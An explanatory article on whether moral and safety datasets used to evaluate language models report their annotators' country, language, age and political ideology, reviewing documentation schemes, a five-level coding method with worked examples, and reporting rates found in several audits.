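# Whether moral and safety datasets report who their annotators were

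## What annotator demographics are and who asked for them to be published

Annotator demographics are facts about the people who label a dataset, such as their age, place of residence, languages and political views. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) use "annotator" for anyone who assigns annotations to raw data, including crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform, and trained researchers.

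Researchers who want to know how a language model handles ethical questions usually compare its answers with a dataset of human judgments. The labels in a moral dataset record what people judge right, wrong, acceptable or morally relevant. The labels in a safety dataset record which prompts or model outputs people consider harmful, or which of several outputs people prefer on grounds that include harm. Both kinds of label are opinions, and the annotator pool is everyone whose opinions went into them.

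### From five judgments to one score

In an invented item from a moral dataset, a nurse finds out that her brother cheated in his licensing exam, and she reports him. Five annotators label the item either "acceptable" or "wrong", and three choose "wrong". The dataset maker takes a majority vote and stores only "wrong" as the item's aggregated label. A different team later gives the same scenario to a language model, which earns a point for answering "wrong". The team repeats this for several thousand items and reports in its paper that the model agrees with humans 90% of the time.

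Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) write in *CrowdWorkSheets* that dataset makers commonly collect several judgments per item, merge them, often by majority vote, and release the result as a single "ground truth". They warn that merging can hide disagreement worth knowing about and exclude the views of annotators in the minority.

Before the majority vote is taken, the file has five rows for the item, one per annotator. Afterwards it has one row, which doesn't show that two annotators found the nurse's report acceptable. Even a file that keeps all five votes may not show who the annotators were, because the dataset maker may never have asked them or may have withheld their answers.

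The mix of annotators can change a model's score. Suppose three of the five annotators live in country A and two in country B, and the vote splits by country. A model that answers "wrong" gets full marks, although it agrees with only three of the five people and with no one in country B. If every item in the benchmark split this way, a model could score 100% against the labels while matching only 60% of the individual judgments. If the dataset maker had instead recruited two people from A and three from B, the label would be "acceptable" and the same answers would score zero. Real disagreement is never this tidy, and on plenty of items nearly everyone agrees, but a reader who has only the score can't tell whether the annotators mostly agreed or split by country.

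The votes alone would show the three-to-two split, and a description of the pool (60% from A, 40% from B) would show the mix of countries, but neither would show that the split followed country. To see that, a reader needs annotator-level records, which are released rows that link one annotator's judgment to an anonymous identifier and, where the dataset maker collected them, to that person's demographics. The pool description is a smaller request, and it is enough to tell a reader which people the word "humans" refers to.

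### Country, language, age and ideology

The annotators' country, language, age and political ideology matter most for claims about human morality. Each is slightly harder to specify than it seems.

Country can mean residence or origin. Someone who grew up in Lagos and now works in Houston counts as American by residence and Nigerian by origin, and it isn't obvious which better predicts her view of the nurse. Dataset makers often recruit only people who live in a particular country, such as the United States. This doesn't establish where annotators are from, since a pool of US residents could include many immigrants or none. Published guidance varies on which meaning to use. *Authors*, an ethics advice page from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for research on language technology, gives country of origin as an example of what to report. Annotators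 for *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of human judgments about faces, agreed to have their nationality and ancestry published, neither of which is residence.

An annotator's native language is distinct from their proficiency in the language of the task. One worked example in Bender and Friedman covers about 19,000 English tweets that expert annotators and crowdworkers had labelled for hate speech. Of the 16 experts, 12 gave Danish as their native language, and only one listed English, alongside Danish. All 16 would presumably have met a requirement for fluent English, but a reader who saw only that requirement would probably picture a very different group. A dataset's language tag, such as "en-US", identifies the variety of English in the texts, but the annotators may speak another.

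Age is the easiest demographic to interpret, provided it is reported with a date and some idea of the distribution. A range of 18 to 70 could describe a pool where nine out of ten people are under 35.

An ideology question usually asks people to place themselves on a scale, from left to right or from very liberal to very conservative. It measures how people label themselves, given the politics they have in mind, and not their views on particular issues, their party membership or how they vote. The labels also mean different things in different countries. "Liberal" means left of centre in the United States, but in Australia it is the name of the main centre-right party. Answers pooled from several countries are therefore hard to interpret unless each one is listed with the person's country.

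A complete set of the four fields narrows down whose judgments a dataset contains, but it can still leave out differences that affect the labels. Díaz and colleagues point out that demographics don't always show who has the experience relevant to a task. They cite a project on tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which annotators with ties to the community labelled the tweets quite differently from social work graduate students who had trained for the task. Country and language would very likely be the same for both groups.

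### The reason for asking

Bender and Friedman took their idea from psychology and medicine, where researchers must give some standard information about the population they studied. They observed that language technology papers tended to report only whether the annotators were experts or crowdworkers. To fix this, they proposed the data statement, a structured description of a language dataset with an entry for annotator demographics. Its stated purpose is to help developers and users understand, among other things, "how experimental results might generalize".

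They make the argument separately for training data and test data. The make-up of training data affects how a system will behave once people use it, while the make-up of test data, which includes moral benchmarks, affects what anyone can measure about the system and so how broadly a scientific claim applies. The ACL's ethics page gives the example of an experiment in which most participants were men, so the results may apply only to men. The same reasoning applies to other groups and to labels.

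Bender and Friedman argue that a person's "social address" shapes their experience with language, which in turn shapes how they perceive what they annotate. Díaz and colleagues put more weight on the labour market. Crowdwork platforms present workers as interchangeable, and the people who post tasks select workers mostly by quality scores, so nobody tracks whose values end up in the data. Yet worker pools differ by country. In research that Díaz and colleagues cite, more than 60% of annotators in the United States are women, while in most of the world crowdworkers are disproportionately men. A dataset maker who filters by country may therefore change the gender balance unintentionally.

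### What the proposals ask for

The annotator entry in the 2018 data statement lists age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, and training in linguistics or another relevant discipline. It covers the people who wrote the annotation guidelines as well as those who followed them. It does not include country or ideology.

In the hate-speech example, Bender and Friedman could fill in nearly everything for the 16 experts: 3 men and 13 women, aged 20 to 40, with their ethnicities, languages and social class. For the 1,065 crowdworkers who labelled tweets through the platform CrowdFlower, only country of residence was known, and the list has no field for it. The entry also records that the researcher chose the experts for their understanding of intersectional feminism, to test whether it changed the labels. This comes close to reporting ideology, but it was included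 because of the study's design, not because the schema requires it. Another example covers interviews with staff of the international tribunal for Rwanda. A transcription company made the first transcripts, and Bender and Friedman note in the entry that no information about the transcribers was available. They argue that an explicit "not available" is more informative than silence.

*Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes a 2020 workshop at which 38 practitioners from 16 countries tried out the schema, many of them on their own datasets, and the revision that followed. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) wrote the current guide, Version 3, which is called *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. Its annotator entry now separates first language from proficiency in the language of the data, and adds the number of annotators.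 Under the guide, dataset makers should also give the dates of the annotation work, describe each role separately, and note whether people reported their own demographics or somebody estimated them. If software produced the labels, dataset makers should describe, as far as possible, the people behind the software's training data.

According to McMillan-Major and Bender, readers can use this information to judge whether a dataset suits a particular purpose, and third parties can later make the same judgment for populations the dataset maker never considered. The list still omits country and ideology. But its items are suggestions, and under the guide, dataset makers should use categories that fit the local context, so they can add both.

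*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a list of questions for machine-learning datasets of every kind, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. The revised text of January 2020 includes a question about who was involved in collecting the data, such as students, crowdworkers or contractors, and how they were paid, but none about the demographics of annotators as such. Another question is whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for instance by age or gender. The maker of a moral dataset could stretch this one to cover annotators, on the view that their judgments are the data. Gebru and colleagues note that data statements cover labellers' native language and socioeconomic status, and they leave such questions to people who adapt the datasheet to their own field.

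Two completed datasheets differ in how they cover annotator demographics. The datasheet for *BEDD* (2023), a dataset for training and testing game-playing agents, answers the workforce question by listing 20 contractors paid 20 dollars an hour and 65 crowdworkers paid about 15. This answers the question fully but includes no demographic information. The datasheet for *A View From Somewhere* mentions annotators' age, gender identity, nationality and ancestry, but under the question about consent.

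Díaz and colleagues wrote their CrowdWorkSheets framework specifically for crowdsourced annotation, and its questions come closest to the reasoning of someone who has to interpret a label. They ask dataset makers whether annotators were selected by sociodemographic characteristics, whether those characteristics could have affected the labels, whether the pool includes the communities that a model trained on the data may affect, and how individual responses relate to the released label. The framework doesn't specify which characteristics to report, and it requests aggregated sociodemographic statistics only if the dataset makers have them.

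They also ask which perspectives the dataset maker would consider harmful to include, and how the maker screened them out. In their hypothetical case study on the toxicity of 20,000 tweets, the team drops annotators who fail to mark certain tweets as toxic, to keep out members of hateful online communities. This filters annotators by something very like ideology, which a table of ages and genders would not show.

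The Responsible NLP Checklist has the most institutional force. (NLP is natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language.) NAACL 2022's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* introduced it as part of submitting a paper, and ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system for ACL conferences, still uses it. Question D5 asks whether authors reported the "basic demographic and geographic characteristics" of the annotator population. The guidance beneath it is less clear, because it recommends a data statement describing the "author population", which would ordinarily mean the people who wrote the texts. Authors should also declare the presence of information protected under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and political views appear only as an example of such information.

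Authors may answer "No" if they justify it, and that answer isn't grounds for rejection. Readers can now look up the answer, because accepted papers include their completed checklist as an appendix under a rule that ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Only counts of papers can show whether the question has changed what authors report.

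| Proposal | Country | Language | Age | Ideology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Friedman, data statement, 2018 | Not listed | Native language | Listed | Not listed |
| McMillan-Major and Bender, data statement Version 3, 2024 | Not listed | First language and proficiency | Listed | Not listed |
| Gebru and colleagues, datasheet | No question | No question; native language suggested as an addition | No question | No question |
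| Díaz and colleagues, CrowdWorkSheets | Not named; any statistics held | Not named; any statistics held | Not named; any statistics held | Not named; perspectives sought or screened out |
| ACL Rolling Review, checklist question D5 | "Geographic characteristics" | Not named | Not named | Only as protected information to declare |

The blanks under country and ideology probably reflect where the lists came from. Bender and Friedman were thinking about how background affects a person's perception of language, and native language and linguistic training are sensible things to ask about when annotators label parts of speech or transcribe an interview. But an annotator who labels the case of the nurse who reports her brother is making a moral judgment. If the aim is to know whose judgments a result may generalise to, Bender and Friedman's own argument supports adding country and politics to their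 list. A dataset maker can currently complete a data statement or a datasheet in full without publishing annotators' country or politics.

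## How to tell whether a dataset reports its annotators' demographics

Checking a dataset takes three steps: listing every group whose judgment shaped the data, reading everything the dataset maker published about those groups, and coding four fields (country, language, age and political ideology) for each group. Two people applying these steps to the same paper can easily reach different answers, so it helps to set the rules first.

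### Listing the groups

Several groups of people usually shape a moral dataset. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 12,000 short narratives in English. Each one has a norm, a situation, and two things a character might do, one that follows the norm and one that breaks it. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the stories and also determined the labels, because each worker wrote one action as moral and the other as immoral. A reader who searches the paper for "labellers" could miss these workers, even though a model has to match their judgments.

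For each story, the workers chose from three norms taken from *Social Chemistry 101* (2020). Emelin and colleagues had already left out norms that they considered controversial or value-neutral. *Social Chemistry 101* starts from 104,000 one-sentence situations, many of them titles of Reddit posts or of letters to the advice column Dear Abby. Crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, and workers then judged the rules and the actions in them.

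A full list of the people who shaped Moral Stories includes those who posted on Reddit or wrote to Dear Abby, the workers who wrote and judged the rules, the researchers who dropped the controversial rules, the story writers, and whoever validated the stories and cut them from about 14,000 to 12,000. The rule writers and story writers matter most for a claim about moral agreement, since they decided what counts as right. The researchers' filter matters too, because it probably removed many cases that people from different places would disagree on.

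Forum voters also count as annotators. In *SCRUPLES* (2021), a dataset of 32,000 real-life anecdotes, the labels are distributions of judgments by members of an online community. Nobody recruited these people for a study, so they may never have been asked their age.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how papers at the main language technology conferences describe their annotators, offers a useful rule for telling groups of annotators apart. Its unit is the annotation task, in which annotators follow the same instructions and work on the same data. If crowdworkers label a set of posts and experts then label them again, the paper has two tasks, and a good description of the experts doesn't cover the crowdworkers. Even trained coders find it hard to count tasks. Kunilovskaya and colleagues dropped 20 of the 61 papers they first chose for hand coding,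 either because the coders couldn't settle how many tasks there were or because at least two coders thought there were more than three.

### Where to look

Dataset makers scatter information about annotators' demographics across the main text, the appendices, the ethics and limitations sections, any data statement, and the dataset card (the description on the site that hosts the files). A reader also has to check the files to confirm that annotator-level records exist.

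Checking only the annotator heading of a data statement can give the wrong answer. In the data statement for Moral Stories, Emelin and colleagues put "N/A" for annotator demographics, but they report the age bands, gender, ethnicity, education, economic class and location of all 130 contributors under "speaker demographic". This placement is correct, because the speakers in a data statement are the people who produced the text.

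It helps to copy out the sentence that supports each code and note its location and the date, since dataset cards change. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested a language model on the hand-coded tasks, then had it code 2,667 tasks and required it to quote the passage behind the numbers it extracted.

### Five levels for a field

Each field gets one of five codes for each group. The examples below are for country, in an invented pool of 200 annotators.

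| Level | What the reader finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing about the field for this group | "We recruited 200 crowdworkers" |
| Recruitment filter only | A condition for taking part | "Workers had to live in the United States" |
| Summary for the pool | Counts, percentages or a range for the people who took part | "180 lived in the United States and 20 in Canada" |
| Annotator-level record | A row for each judgment, with an anonymous identifier and that person's answer | A "country" column beside an "annotator ID" column |
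| Available only on request | A statement that the dataset maker holds the information and may share it | "Contact us for demographic data" |

The first four levels run from least to most informative. A recruitment filter shows who was eligible but not who took part. If a dataset maker gives both a filter and a summary, the field gets the higher of the two codes. The last level covers information that must be requested, and until someone asks and gets an answer, the reader knows no more than if the field were absent.

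Haber and colleagues summarized the annotator pool for a 2023 study of online attacks in Singapore, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues reprint the summary as an example of thorough reporting. Of the 14 annotators, 11 were Indonesian, two were Malaysian and one declined to answer. They lived mainly in the country of their nationality. Twelve were native or near-native speakers of Indonesian, eight were between 18 and 29, and six were in their thirties. Country, language and age therefore each count as "summary for the pool". Ideology counts as absent on this evidence, because the passage doesn't mention politics.

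A yes-or-no code would lose most of this. Listing the countries of those 14 people would count as "yes", and so would a single line saying that annotators had to live in the US. A percentage calculated from such codes over a hundred datasets would mix pools readers can describe with pools they can't.

### A published codebook and how well people agreed on it

The codebook behind *Who Annotates in NLP?* is a good model in several ways. It has 26 categories, most with a fixed set of permitted answers, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues refined it through pilot coding and long group discussions. At least two people coded each paper independently and then discussed their differences, and a third person settled any that remained. The codebook covers all four fields and separates country of origin from country of residence. It records language proficiency as native, non-native, mixed or not reported,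 and records age, origin, residence and political orientation each as yes or no.

Some of the rules are looser than they look. The language model is told to answer "yes" for residence only when the paper gives actual values, but also to accept indirect references, such as poets from a local club or staff of an American university. In the sample answer provided with the instructions, an invented hate-speech dataset gets a "yes" for residence because of a residence filter. Education counts as reported whenever the annotators are classed as highly expert, on the reasoning that someone must have checked their qualifications. A coder may also enter "native" for language if the annotators' ethnicity matches the language of the task, so a Korean American who grew up speaking only English could be recorded as a native speaker of Korean.

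The five-level scheme would code the filter as "filter" and the local poets as "absent". A reporting rate for residence from this codebook is best read as the share of tasks that give some clue to where the annotators live.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also describe their own 12 coders in an appendix headed "Annotator demographics". They report the coders' gender, countries of origin and fluency in English, but not their ages or politics. They note that most of the coders worked at institutions in Germany and Austria. Their instructions count this kind of indirect reference as reporting residence.

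To see how reliable the coding was, they compared the answers that human coders had given separately on 71 tasks. They report the percentage of matching answers and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement, which for a yes-or-no question and two coders is the share of tasks on which they differ. Dₑ is the disagreement expected from pairing all the answers at random. Alpha is 1 when the coders always agree, 0 when they do no better than random pairing, and negative when they do worse.

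| Field | Same answer | Alpha | Both coders "yes" | Only one coder "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98.6% | 0.949 | about 11 tasks | 1 task |
| Gender | 97.2% | 0.893 | 10 tasks | 2 tasks |
| Country of residence | 84.5% | 0.336 | 4 tasks | 11 tasks |
| Country of origin | 88.7% | −0.052 | 0 tasks | 8 tasks |

Kunilovskaya and colleagues published the percentages and the alphas. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from those figures, assuming that two coders answered yes or no on all 71 tasks.

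Origin has the strangest result, since the coders agreed on 63 of 71 tasks and alpha was still below zero. The two coders gave 142 answers in total, 8 "yes" and 134 "no". The observed disagreement is 8/71, or 0.1127. The expected disagreement is 2 × 8 × 134 / (142 × 141), or 0.1071, which is slightly smaller, so alpha is −0.052. When almost every answer is "no", randomly paired answers rarely differ, so disagreement on just eight tasks is enough to make alpha negative.

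The figure is also unstable because there are so few positives. If both coders had answered "yes" on two of the eight disputed tasks, alpha would have been 0.36, which is higher than the figure for residence. Kunilovskaya and colleagues conclude that the negative value doesn't show substantive disagreement. They are right that nobody should read much into the number, but the counts aren't reassuring. On eight tasks one coder thought the paper gave the annotators' origin, and the other disagreed every time. The codebook defines nationality as country of birth, which may partly explain the disagreement, since a paper that calls its annotators "Indian" could be referring to their birth, citizenship or residence.

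Residence is the more worrying result because it had more positives. At least one coder found residence in 15 tasks, but both found it in only four. Age is much easier to code, presumably because papers state it directly if they report it at all, while they can imply residence in many ways. The language model did somewhat better on residence, with an alpha of 0.529 against the final human answers on 64 tasks.

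Political orientation has an alpha of 1.000 only because neither coder found any reported cases, so the alpha doesn't show whether they would agree on one.

### A worked example

*HISTOIRESMORALES* (Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues, 2025) adapts Moral Stories into French so that researchers can compare how language models handle the same moral situations in two languages. GPT-3.5 translated the stories. Annotators rated 100 sample translations for meaning, grammar, names and fit with French culture, and Leteno and colleagues used the errors in these translations to improve the prompt. Annotators then compared old and new translations of another 100 stories. Finally, four French annotators marked whether 500 norms, with moral and immoral actions, fitted French views.

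Three groups need codes: the 130 people who wrote the English stories and so set the labels, the ten students who worked on the French version, and the four people who checked the values. The four were presumably among the ten students, since Leteno and colleagues report ten annotators in total.

Leteno and colleagues' paper has a full data statement, with the annotator entry filled in. The annotators were ten adult students who earned course credits. Eight had a graduate degree and two a bachelor's. Eight were in computer science, one in linguistics and one in sociolinguistics. Leteno and colleagues say they collected no other data about the annotators, in keeping with privacy law.

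If a reader codes that entry alone, country, language, ideology and age are all absent, even though the heading is filled in. Age counts as absent because "adult" sets a minimum without giving anyone's age.

The rest of the paper fills some of them. Under "language variety", Leteno and colleagues write that most annotators are native French speakers, and an appendix specifies the French spoken in France. Language therefore gets "summary for the pool", though the summary is loose because "most" of ten people could mean six or nine. The students also filled in a form about their languages, so the entry's claim about what was collected isn't quite accurate.

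The limitations section describes the four people who checked the values as native French speakers based in France, but it doesn't report where the other six live. The appendix doesn't establish this either, because someone who speaks the French of France may well live in Brussels. The paper doesn't report the annotators' ages or politics.

| Group | Country | Language | Age | Ideology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
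| 130 writers of the English stories | Summary: 98.5% live in the US | Absent | Summary: age bands | Absent |
| 10 students who worked on the French version | Absent for the group as a whole | Summary: "most" are native French speakers | Absent | Absent |
| 4 people who checked the values | Summary: all live in France | Summary: all are native French speakers | Absent | Absent |

These codes come from the two papers. A coder would next check the dataset card and the released files to see whether any code should be raised.

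Leteno and colleagues report that the dataset's norms were aligned with French values in 98% of cases, counting an item as aligned if at most one of the four annotators disagreed. The evidence that the stories suit France is thus the opinion of four people there, whose ages and politics are unknown, about judgments made mostly by people in the United States. Leteno and colleagues acknowledge that French people in general may differ from the norms in ways the dataset can't show, because it doesn't include some topics on which the two countries diverge strongly, such as carrying weapons.

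### Inferences to avoid

Readers can't tell who the annotators were from the name of the platform used to hire them. Haber and colleagues hired theirs through Upwork, and no reader could have guessed from this that 11 of the 14 were Indonesian. Readers can also imagine a more international pool than the real one. Leteno and colleagues write that the original stories came from participants in different countries, which is true only because of two of the 130 contributors. Emelin and colleagues report that the other 128 lived in the United States.

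The language of a dataset also doesn't reveal the language of its annotators. Emelin and colleagues say their stories are mainly in mainstream US English and cite the contributors' self-reported demographics as the reason, but the demographics they list don't include language. They seem to have inferred the variety of English from where the contributors live. This is probably right about the text, but some of the writers may have grown up speaking Spanish or Tagalog. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tell their language model not to infer proficiency from the dataset's language or from the annotators' country alone.

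Readers of a translated dataset can attribute one group's demographics to another. The age bands in Moral Stories describe the people who wrote the English stories, not the students who checked the French translation. The opposite mistake is probably more tempting. Someone who sees French text and French annotators may assume that French people decided which actions were moral, but those labels came with the English stories. For the same reason, a multilingual dataset needs a separate row for each language that had its own annotators.

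Researchers may have asked for demographics that their paper doesn't report. Kunilovskaya and colleagues define "no" as meaning only that the paper doesn't give the information, and they don't treat a gap as evidence of what the researchers did. An explicit statement is more useful, as Bender and Friedman argued. Leteno and colleagues stated what they collected, so a reader can conclude that they probably have no record of the students' politics to release. If a dataset maker doesn't say what was collected, the coder can write and ask. Until a reply comes, "absent" means only that the information wasn't in the documents the coder read, as of the date of reading.

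## How often language datasets report each field

Most researchers who collect human annotations publish nothing about the annotators' age, country or politics. The largest count comes from Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who searched titles and abstracts from six ACL conferences and journals between 2018 and 2025. They looked for 34 terms, such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", and found 1,995 papers, which they coded with a language model (Gemini-3.1-Pro). Of these, 1,603 described annotation that the model could code, covering 2,667 annotation tasks.

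The table shows the share of tasks for which authors reported each field, before and after the Responsible NLP Checklist arrived in 2022.

| Field | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

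Authors report language most often, for 24.0% of tasks over the whole period. Reporting of age and gender rose steeply from almost nothing, but more than nine in ten recent tasks still lack this information.

The rise in reporting of residence narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so it could be due to chance. It may also understate a real improvement. The codebook counts recruitment filters as reports of residence, and researchers mostly apply these filters to crowdworkers. The share of tasks done by crowdworkers fell from 46.7% to 25.0% between the two periods, so there were probably fewer filters to count.

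Authors reported annotators' political orientation for only 15 tasks in eight years, and that count is uncertain. None of the hand-coded tasks included such a report, so nobody knows how well the model recognises one. If it wrongly answered "yes" for 0.5% of tasks, it would produce about 13 false reports. It could also have missed some real ones, but even 30 reports would cover only about 1% of tasks.

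### Tasks about subjective and social matters

These rates cover every kind of annotation. In more than half of the tasks, people judged a model's output, for instance by rating the fluency of a translation, and few readers would want to know those annotators' political views. A moral dataset would probably fall under the codebook's category for subjective language and social meaning, which includes sentiment, stance, humour, toxicity and bias.

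Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers in this category report annotator demographics somewhat more often than other papers, but that their reporting overall is no better. Fewer than 35% of them report whether annotators were native speakers. That is a higher share than among other papers, but the association is weak (Cramér's V of 0.088, on a scale from 0 to 1).

The published counts also limit how high the reporting rates for the other fields could be. The model assigned 543 tasks to this category. If all 15 tasks with a reported political orientation were among them, the rate would be 2.8%. The same calculation gives at most 11% for country of origin and 27% for age. The true rate for each field is lower unless that field was never reported for tasks outside this category.

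Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective tasks report annotators' relevant background, such as age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation. Data statements and datasheets leave out country and political orientation.

### Testing the effect of the 2022 checklist

To see whether reporting improved when the checklist arrived, Kunilovskaya and colleagues first gave each task a score:

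score = number of applicable details reported / number of applicable details

If 12 details apply to a task and the authors report six, the score is 0.5. They then fitted an interrupted time series, a regression that allows a trend to change at a known date:

score = β₀ + β₁ · time + β₂ · post + β₃ · (time × post)

"Post" is 0 before 2022 and 1 from 2022 onwards. If we count time in years from 2022, β₁ is the yearly rise before the checklist, β₂ is the jump in 2022, and β₃ is the change in the yearly rise afterwards. Setting β₂ and β₃ to zero extends the earlier trend past 2022, which estimates what would have happened without the checklist.

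Suppose the average score was 0.40 in 2018 and rose by 0.03 a year to 0.49 in 2021. If that trend had continued, the score would have been 0.52 in 2022 and 0.61 in 2025. If the actual score was 0.54 in 2022 and then rose by 0.01 a year, β₂ would be 0.02 and β₃ would be −0.02. The actual score in 2025 would be 0.57, below the 0.61 predicted from the old trend.

Those numbers are invented, but the real scores followed the same pattern. They rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, shifted up modestly in 2022, and then rose more slowly than the old trend predicted. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. In separate analyses of the three largest venues, EMNLP started with high scores, while ACL and especially NAACL started lower. All three later levelled off at similar scores. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have made reporting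 more uniform, although the venues were already converging before it existed.

The design can't establish that the flatter trend means the checklist slowed progress, and that explanation is hard to believe. The prediction assumes that a straight line fitted to four years of data would have continued for another four, but a score that can't exceed 1 has to level off eventually. Authors probably also add the easiest details first, which would slow later gains.

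Other things also changed around 2022. The ACL checklist was based on one that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had introduced in 2021, so some authors may have improved their reporting early. ACL venues were moving to a shared reviewing system and adopted the checklist at different times. Researchers were also running many more evaluations of model outputs, for which they tend to report less. Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked this last explanation by separating those evaluations from tasks that build datasets. Both trends flattened at about the same time, so the changing mix of tasks can't be the whole cause. The analysis doesn't compare these venues with similar ones that had no checklist, which would help separate the checklist's effect from other changes.

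A more basic problem is that the score barely measures annotator demographics. Language proficiency counts for every task, as do details such as pay, training and the number of annotators. Age, gender, residence, origin and political orientation are expected only for subjective and social tasks, which are about a fifth of the total. More datasets could therefore report age with almost no change in the average score.

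The separate figures for age look more encouraging, rising from 6 tasks to 138. But an average for each four-year period doesn't show whether the increase began in 2020, 2022 or 2024. The checklist may well have prompted authors to report their annotators' ages, but neither analysis shows whether it did.

### Hate-speech datasets

Hate speech labels, like moral labels, depend on annotators' opinions. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages, including datasets of offensive and abusive language. Most came from a catalogue maintained by researchers in the field. Because the catalogue had few entries after 2023, they added datasets from the first three pages of results in three Google Scholar searches.

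No annotator demographics could be found for 78 of the 135 datasets (58%). Age and gender were each available for 33 datasets, language for 32, and education for 18. Some information about location, such as nationality, was also available for 18. Sexual orientation was available for 6 and political leanings for only 3.

Of the 57 datasets that reported some demographics, fewer than a third included annotators' location and about one in 20 included their politics. These omissions matter because, as Wang and colleagues argue, annotators' values shape what counts as hate.

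Wang and colleagues connect the need for demographics to the instructions that annotators receive. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply the dataset maker's definition and try to keep their own views out of it, which a small, trained group can do fairly consistently. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own opinions, and a large pool may capture a wider range of them. But a large pool can still consist of very similar people, so Wang and colleagues call demographic reporting vital for large pools. They also found that reporting was persistently poor for crowdsourced datasets, which tend to have the largest pools.

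Most moral datasets are closer to the descriptive kind. For example, an annotator who decides whether a nurse should report her brother for cheating usually has no set rules to apply.

### Question-answering benchmarks

Reporting is worse for the benchmarks that developers use to test a model's knowledge. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) examined 30 papers that introduced popular sets of questions about encyclopedic facts, common sense, academic subjects or images. They chose the 20 most cited benchmarks with active leaderboards on Papers with Code, plus the ten others that appeared most often in reports on 40 leading language models. Two people coded each paper, the first author and one of 12 outside coders, and their agreement was good (Cohen's kappa, which also allows for chance, was 0.78).

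Human annotators worked on 29 of the 30 benchmarks. The papers for 17 of these gave no demographic information about them. No paper gave annotators' age, gender or ethnicity. One gave their country of origin and three gave the country of recruitment, and all four referred to the United States, Canada or North America in general. Area of expertise was the most common item, reported in five papers.

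Country of recruitment is a filter on who could be recruited, and expertise tells a reader little about an annotator's background. If neither counted as demographics, far more than 17 papers would report none. Kraft and colleagues published an age range for their own coders, 25 to 60, which is more than any of the benchmark papers did for its annotators.

Only 12 of the 30 papers named the language of the benchmark. All but one of the benchmarks are entirely in English, and Kraft and colleagues usually had to infer this from the examples. They also had to assume that the annotators knew English well enough to follow the instructions and write the items.

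Many of these datasets' creators probably thought that annotators' backgrounds were irrelevant because the questions had correct answers. This is reasonable for arithmetic but less so for common sense. SIQA, one of the benchmarks, tests social intelligence, and the right response to a friend's bad news depends partly on custom.

### Earlier studies of documentation

Two large studies published in 2024 show that many datasets have little documentation, but neither counts how many report annotator demographics. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) covers 591 papers that introduced text datasets, all read by one experienced researcher. Of these, 314 mentioned human annotation or validation. About half of the papers with human annotation described no method for selecting, training or managing annotators. Among datasets that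 required combining several judgments into one label, the method was unclear for 46%.

Klie and colleagues recorded whether annotators were volunteers, crowdworkers, contractors or experts, but their coding scheme had no entry for age, country or politics. Their study was about annotation quality, and it seems to have treated who the annotators were as a question of skill. They warn that their figures are optimistic because they sampled popular datasets from leading venues.

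In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) looked at dataset cards on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. In March 2023 the site had 24,065 dataset repositories, and only 7,433 of them had a card with any text. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had text in all five sections of the recommended template, compared with 7.9% of datasets with cards but no downloads.

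The template has an entry for describing the annotators along with the annotation process and tools. But Yang and colleagues checked only whether sections had content, so a card could pass without any annotator demographics. The question-answering papers suggest that popular datasets can have full cards that don't make clear who the annotators were.

### Why the rates differ

The three studies that counted demographics agree closely on some fields and not at all on others.

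| Field | Kunilovskaya and colleagues: annotation tasks, 2022–2025 | Wang and colleagues: hate-speech datasets | Kraft and colleagues: question-answering benchmarks with human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Residence 14.7%, origin 2.9% | 13% (18 of 135) | 14% (4 of 29) |
| Language | 26.2% | 24% (32 of 135) | No count for annotators |
| Age | 7.3% | 24% (33 of 135) | 0% (0 of 29) |
| Ideology | 0.7% | 2% (3 of 135) | No separate count |

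Some of the differences come from whether the count is of datasets or tasks. Suppose a team builds a dataset and reports the annotators' ages, then hires other people for two evaluations without reporting their ages. Age is reported for one out of one if we count datasets, but one out of three if we count tasks.

Counting papers instead of tasks would raise the rate for age to 9.0% at most, still far below the 24% for hate-speech datasets. Across all eight years, Kunilovskaya and colleagues found age reported for 144 tasks, or 5.4%. Even if each of those tasks came from a different paper, only 144 of the 1,603 papers would report age.

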